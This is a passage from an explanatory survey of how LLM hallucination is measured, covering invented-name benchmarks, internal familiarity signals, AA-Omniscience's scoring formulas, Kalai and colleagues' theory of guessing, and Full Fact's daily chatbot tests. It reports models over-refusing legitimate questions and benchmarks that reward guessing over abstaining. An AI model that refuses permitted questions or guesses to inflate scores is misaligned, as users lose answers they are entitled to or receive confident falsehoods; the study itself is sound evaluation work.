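A concept can exist without appearing in Dolma. When Jung and Gonen rechecked a subset, a web search suggested that 4.6 percent of the concepts existed, and 6.9 percent had variants that appeared in Dolma. Removing these did not change their findings. Terms that make sense even if nobody has used them are a harder problem. "Levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real skin condition, so a doctor could guess what it means. Jung and Gonen hold that any information about a non-existent concept is a hallucination by definition, which is more convincing for "Battle for Wagner" than for "levamisole dermatitis". In practice, their grader is more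 lenient and accepts a reply that breaks a term into its parts and guesses at the meaning.

The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also accepts replies that express doubt, ask for context or suggest a spelling mistake. All other replies count as hallucinations. On the full benchmark, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated 33.4 percent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2 percent when asked whether it existed. Asking what a concept means assumes that it exists, and the models often accepted this assumption although they would have expressed doubt if asked directly.

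Hallucination rates differed greatly between models. Across all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3 percent of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3 percent. The table gives rates, in percent, for a sample of 1,200 invented names and includes some models that Jung and Gonen tested only on samples.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
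| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

The effect of the presupposition was clearest in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Its answers almost always expressed doubt about an invented name when the question was whether the thing existed, but gave a location four times out of five when the question was where it was. Larger models were not reliably better. On the same sample, Qwen 3 32B hallucinated more than Qwen 3 14B on every kind of question.

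A reply can also pass and still contain invented information. One question was where the "Delta Air train crash" happened. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and failed. Mistral 7B wrote that it was not a widely known incident, but then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that Jung and Gonen mark as hallucinated. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false or invented information about something related.

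These models answered from memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often correctly decline to answer, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms and in languages other than English.

### Invented species and shops

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, defines hallucination by the training data and includes a similar task. It uses invented names because no model's training data should contain information about them. The researchers made 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", supposedly an animal, by mixing words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. For another 1,950, two language models made up names for businesses, events and brands, a third combined their suggestions, and a program removed any name that a web search found.

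All 13 models tested treated the mixed names as real more often than the made-up businesses, events and brands. GPT-4o did so for 65.9 percent of the mixed names and 18.7 percent of the others. Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 11.5 and 2.3 percent. A made-up Latin species name may be especially convincing because real ones follow a strict pattern and few readers or models can recognize more than a small share of them.

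A model can do well on invented names without recognising that they are invented. Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models declined to discuss real medicines as well as invented ones. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model on invented names, also declined to answer 56.8 percent of the suite's Wikipedia questions, compared with 4.1 percent for GPT-4o. Caution does not fully explain the results, though, because Claude 3 Haiku declined 63.6 percent of the Wikipedia questions but accepted 69.1 percent of the mixed names.

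Jung and Gonen found the same pattern. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain. Jung and Gonen then compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones when researchers test models. The correlations also suggest that models have trouble telling the two apart, so a model that abstains on invented names may also abstain on real people and things that few texts mention.

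### Denying that someone exists

The opposite error is to deny that a real but obscure person exists. The failed search for the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán comes close to this, though the model didn't say that he does not exist. It suggested that he might have played at a lower level or under a slightly different name.

*SimpleQA Verified* instructs graders to mark such a reply as not attempted, but a flat denial as incorrect. One of its examples of an incorrect reply is that Barack Obama has no children. By the same reasoning, "There was no such footballer" would be incorrect because it contradicts the stored name. A user who believed either reply might stop looking for the footballer.

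A grader can catch such a denial only because somebody has recorded that Guzmán exists. One reliable record is enough to prove that a person exists, but proving that nobody fits a description requires searching everywhere such a person might appear. This is feasible if a complete register exists. A lawyer can easily check a citation like the one in Lee's brief by looking up the page in a legal database, because these databases hold the published decisions, but probably no register covers everyone who has played football in Colombia's lower leagues.

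The invented-name tests have this problem too. Bang and colleagues checked their species names against a database of about 145,000 records, but biologists have named well over a million species. A random pair of Latin words is unlikely to match the name of one of the others, but the check does not rule it out. Dolma's documents end in 2023, so a festival that started in 2025 would be missing. A label of "non-existent" can also become false later, for example if someone opens a bookshop called Storyhouse in Hong Kong. Jung and Gonen designed their program so that other researchers can generate new concepts when the old ones start to appear in training data.

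For most names, a careful grader can report only where it looked and that it found no evidence of a bearer. To detect false denials, a test needs real but rare names as well as invented ones, because a model that denied everything would get a perfect score on invented names alone.

### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model might make fewer errors of both kinds if its internal calculations distinguished real names from invented ones. An early study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), looked for such a distinction in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The researchers classed the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities as "known" if the model got at least two facts about the bearer right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many components,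 only a few of which are active at a time. One component was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown.

These components affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller model refused almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, although it normally declined. But the labels were based on what the model could recall, so a real player about whom it recalled nothing counted as unknown, just like Wilson Brown.

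Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, separated the two cases. The study used four Polish models and 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories, including athletes. It measured how concentrated a model's activity was after it had read the question and before it wrote anything. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, that neuron's share is

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² ÷ (sum of all the squared activities),

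and the concentration is the sum of the squared shares, Σ *p*ᵢ². With four neurons, the concentration is 1 if only one is active and 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 if all are equally active.

Brzezinka calculated this and a similar measure for every layer of each model and reported how well the better one separated two groups of athletes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the groups do not overlap. Depending on the model, the scores were 0.95 to 0.98 for famous and invented athletes, and 0.97 to 1.00 for famous and obscure real athletes. For obscure real and invented athletes, they were only 0.70 to 0.82, and Brzezinka thinks that the spelling of the invented names may explain some or all of that separation. So the signal mainly distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

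Familiarity with a name also doesn't mean that the model will answer correctly. The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes at 0.95, but none of the 42 famous athletes got a correct answer from it in all five attempts. The largest model did so for 19. The models also hardly ever declined to answer. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, most of them obscure or invented, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply.

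Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer a possible explanation for this gap, although their questions were not specifically about names. They compared the model's score for the likeliest first token of an answer with its score for the likeliest first token of an abstention:

Δ = answer score − abstention score.

The model favours answering if Δ is zero or more. In ten models, Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions they could not answer. But Δ was zero or more for 27 percent of those questions on average. Parts of the model that favour answering acted early, and parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

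In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested whether the signal also affects refusals. Pushing the internal state of Gemma-4-12B towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusals on well-known names from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered its refusals on unknown names from 73 percent to zero. The signal also correlated with views of a name's Polish Wikipedia page, at 0.28 to 0.57 in models with extra training on Polish text and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models.

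### Familiarity and reference

A familiar name need not have a bearer. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares statements about famous fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with statements about places the researchers invented. It labels both kinds "neither", since none of these places exists. In tests on 21 models, putting 100 statements about the newly invented places before a question often made a model stop accepting more than half of the true statements it had accepted before. Statements about the famous places generally had less effect. *Matter of Bourguignon* may become familiar to future models, because people have written about Lee's brief, but there will still be no such decision.

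An unfamiliar name can still refer to someone. On Kripke's account, Luke's "Peano" referred to Peano although Luke had almost no information about him. If a model can inherit reference in the same way, "Juan Guzmán" can still refer to the footballer when the model's signal for the name is weak.

A familiarity signal also doesn't indicate which bearer a name has on a given occasion. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether five models' internal representations were similar for mentions of the same thing and different for mentions of different things. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. This suggests that they partly distinguish bearers, but two mentions of an invented court decision could also have similar representations.

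The signal can indicate whether a model has much information about a name. A developer could use it to make a model search or abstain before it writes an answer. Brzezinka found that it worked about as well as other methods that decide before the model answers, though methods that examine the finished answer were better on average at predicting errors.

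## From verdicts to a hallucination rate

Getting a model to abstain more often will change its hallucination rate, but how much the rate changes, and even whether it rises or falls, depends on the formula. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions, and nobody disputes the verdicts on their answers. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Model B gets 30 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 60.

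Let *N* be the number of questions, *c* the correct answers, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the abstentions.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* ÷ *N* | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | *i* ÷ *N* | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | *i* ÷ (*c* + *i*) | 25% | 25% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 2*c* ÷ (2*N* − *a*) | 66.7% | 42.9% |
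| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | *i* ÷ (*N* − *c*) | 50% | 14.3% |
| AA-Omniscience Index | 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ *N* | 40 | 20 |

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the last two measures. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models had to answer from memory. The paper's formulas also allow for partially correct answers, but this example has none.

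Model A scores higher on accuracy, F1 and the index. Model B answers a smaller share of all questions wrongly and has a lower hallucination rate by AA-Omniscience's definition. Of the answers each model gave, one in four is wrong.

F1 penalizes guessing only weakly. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator, and 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 33 percent for Model A and 21 percent for Model B.

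### The questions a model did not get right

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose Model A learns the answers to the 20 questions it had abstained on. It now has 80 right answers and the same 20 wrong ones, so its hallucination rate rises from 50 to 100 percent, although it makes no more false statements than before. Replacing even one abstention with a right answer raises the rate, from 20/40 to 20/39.

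Easy questions don't affect the denominator, which is an advantage because the rate is meant to show what a model does when it lacks the answer. If the test makers dropped 30 questions that Model A had answered correctly, its accuracy would fall from 60 to 43 percent and its share of wrong answers would rise from 20 to 29 percent, but its hallucination rate would still be 50 percent.

The hallucination rate doesn't show how far to trust the answers a model gives. In the first results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku's figures were 16 and 26 percent. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49 of every 100 questions and Haiku on about 22. But of the answers each model gave, excluding partially correct ones, about 56 percent of GPT-5's and 58 percent of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku had the lower hallucination rate because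 it abstained far more often, and the answers it gave were no more reliable.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash later had a hallucination rate of 91 percent, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. It was also one of the three most accurate models at the time, answering 54 percent of questions correctly in Artificial Analysis's results. The hallucination rate covers only the 46 percent it didn't answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 42 questions in 100.

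Partially correct answers enlarge the denominator without counting as hallucinations. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke, the stored answer is 24.8, so "28.0" is incorrect, but "25" is partially correct. The grading instructions are not entirely consistent. "100.2 million" is correct when the stored answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the stored answer is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary. The instructions are also more lenient about hedging than OpenAI's instructions for SimpleQA. If a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted.

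The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that never answered would score 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

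### Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2 percent

Different models lead on different measures in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy (79 percent) and the best index (67), which the company now calls the net score. The two figures imply that it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, so its hallucination rate must be between 51 and 63 percent, depending on how the published figures were rounded.

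Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon follows, also at 4 percent, and then the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for a model with about a billion parameters. Models this small can't store many facts, so they presumably get low rates by abstaining on most questions.

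*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. The article's summary states that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which is a misreading, because the rate covers only the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly. If Carbon got exactly 45 percent right, it was wrong on 4.2 percent of the remaining 55 percent, or about 2.3 questions in 100, and on fewer if it got more right.

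Other reports on Carbon seem to contradict each other. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed Carbon, at its high reasoning setting, first on AA-Omniscience when Google announced it on 28 October. On the same day, Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reported that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. Six days later, the headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called it the model least likely to hallucinate. The reports may refer to different reasoning settings, since the medium setting now has the lowest rate.

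Carbon's 4.2 percent on AA-Omniscience and the 30 percent that was the best result on HalluHard do not show that hallucination has fallen sevenfold. HalluHard's rate is a share of claims in long replies, which a grader checks against the sources the model cites. AA-Omniscience's is a share of questions, graded against stored answers without search. An abstention adds to AA-Omniscience's denominator and so lowers its rate, but it adds no claim to HalluHard's. Recalculating Carbon's rate from all its verdicts with another denominator would still not make the two comparable, because the tests use different questions.

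Changing a benchmark's questions is enough to make its old and new scores incomparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and now uses a different grader. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. By contrast, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 hardly differ, with a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. A sample of questions can stand in for others from the same collection, but not for a test built in another way.

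### Valid outputs and errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because of how developers train and score them. It divides all plausible outputs into a set *V* of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. A model's error rate is the probability that it produces an output in *E*.

They then compare writing valid text with the apparently easier task of recognising it. Suppose a model learns only from valid text. Someone sets it a quiz in which half the items come from that text and the other half are random errors. The model's verdict on an item is "valid" if the probability that it would produce the item is more than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Both ways of getting an item wrong reveal something about what the model writes:

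- *It accepts an error.* The model must produce that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, at least a tenth of its output consists of errors.
- *It rejects a valid item.* That item has a low probability. If the model's probabilities roughly match the training text overall, low-probability items still make up about the right share of its output. Valid items can fill only a little of that share when errors greatly outnumber them, so errors fill the rest.

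Adding these together gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items it gets wrong) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from each kind of item making up half of the quiz. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small.

Birthdays are a good example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern helps to find the right one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pre-trained will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's own birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

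The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program could answer from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make an error. Its output would not match the training text, so δ would be large.

The proof doesn't depend on what makes an output valid, but someone still has to decide which outputs belong in *V* and which in *E*. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treated the documents as the only standard of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated if and only if it could produce statements that were not in Wikipedia. In the newer paper, *E* can contain plausible falsehoods instead, and the same inequality holds.

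### Penalties and confidence thresholds

Further training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think that popular benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. With that scoring, a guess can only help. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and the following rules:

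- a correct answer earns 1 point,
- "I don't know" earns 0, and
- a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If *q* is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2 in one place, apparently by mistake.) A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 70 percent sure should abstain, since it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

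The threshold can reverse the order of the two invented models:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −120 | −60 |

They tie at 0.75 because 75 percent of each model's answers are right. These totals assume that the models answer the same questions whatever the penalty. In a test that followed the proposal, a good model would answer fewer questions as the stated threshold rose.

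That is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions. If the instructions don't state it, a model can lose points just because its developer expected a different penalty. AA-Omniscience only partly follows this advice. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. The index's penalty of one point corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so a model that answered only when it was 90 percent sure would miss out on points. Epoch AI's instructions for *SimpleQA Verified* state that there is no penalty for guessing, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.

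### Cases that fit the division badly

Ambiguous questions are a problem for both the theory and the scoring. Suppose a test asks when Dick Hanley was born, and the stored answer is for the swimmer. If a model can correctly give the birth years of both the swimmer and the football coach, but nothing in the question identifies which man is meant, its answer has an even chance of matching the stored one. At *t* = 0.75, its expected score for answering is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain even though it could give either man's birth year correctly. A reply asking which Hanley the user means presumably scores 0, the same as "I don't know".

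Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can classify that answer from the question and reply alone. They suggest extending the theory with "hidden context" that the grader sees but the model doesn't. The grader could then classify the answer, but the model would be penalised for failing to guess what the user meant. They also mention clarifying questions as a way to express uncertainty, though their scoring doesn't distinguish a helpful question from a plain refusal.

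Sentences without a truth-value, such as "*Matter of Bourguignon* dates from 2014" on Strawson's view and "Hanley was born in 1936" on Field's, fit badly for a different reason. If errors are plausible falsehoods, neither sentence is an error, but it would be odd to call them valid. Kalai and colleagues could reply that *E* may be any set of unwanted outputs, so a test maker can put these sentences in it without settling their truth-value. They treat nonsense similarly, adding it as a third set and counting it towards the error rate. This reply seems good for an invented court decision, but someone still has to decide how much of the Hanley biography is unwanted.

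The theory can mostly handle facts that change, because it gives each prompt its own valid and erroneous responses. "Tokyo" can be a valid answer to a question about the most recent Summer Olympics in a prompt dated 2023 and an error in one dated 2025. If the prompt has no date, the date becomes hidden context. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, but a web page that was right in 2023 may be wrong by the time a model answers. Kalai and colleagues say that faulty training text in general should make real error rates higher than the proof's minimum, which seems right here too.

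They also concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are too few categories. In the theory, a long answer with even one falsehood is an error, although they suggest that degrees of hallucination would be natural for such answers. They defend the three categories as an improvement on two, because a model can at least abstain.

### Asking once and asking every day

All these formulas start from one verdict per question. Since models usually draw their tokens at random, another attempt might have produced a different verdict. In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question only once. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the index had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, 0.005 would be half a point on the published scale.

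A model's overall accuracy can be stable even when its individual answers vary. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on every question, independently of the others. On 6,000 questions, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out. On 22 questions, the standard deviation would be 10.7 points. One attempt per question is therefore enough to estimate an average over thousands of questions, but it reveals little about how reliably the model answers any particular question.

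Full Fact took the opposite approach in its first benchmark report, published in October 2026. Its fact-checkers and data scientists put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, which makes about 70 attempts at each question. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People annotated the replies and scored them on five criteria:

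- *factuality*, which includes avoiding hallucination and representing the evidence correctly,
- *transparency* about sources and uncertainty,
- *timeliness*, meaning that the information is current,
- *consistency* over time and between different wordings of a question, and
- *civic responsibility*, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A grader who recorded only one nation's rule could mark such an answer correct.

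Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. The report's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes the kind of change that a test on a single day can't detect. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, asking once has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. Asking on ten days reduces that to about 35 percent, if the errors are independent.

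Repeated answers need their own scoring method. Averaged over many days, this chatbot is right 90 percent of the time. Some tests require a correct answer every time, and the chatbot has only a 35 percent chance of passing one that runs for ten days. The average is useful for estimating how many false answers reach users, and the stricter method is useful for finding which questions a chatbot can be trusted with. Both methods should still measure factuality rather than consistency, because a chatbot can be perfectly consistent while giving the same outdated rule for 70 days.

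Daily testing also detects changes not caused by random draws. A company may update its chatbot overnight, or a search may return a different page on Monday than on Sunday. To tell these causes apart, a tester could ask the same question many times within an hour and save the pages the chatbot cites. If the answers vary as much within the hour as between days, random draws are probably enough to explain the day-to-day variation.
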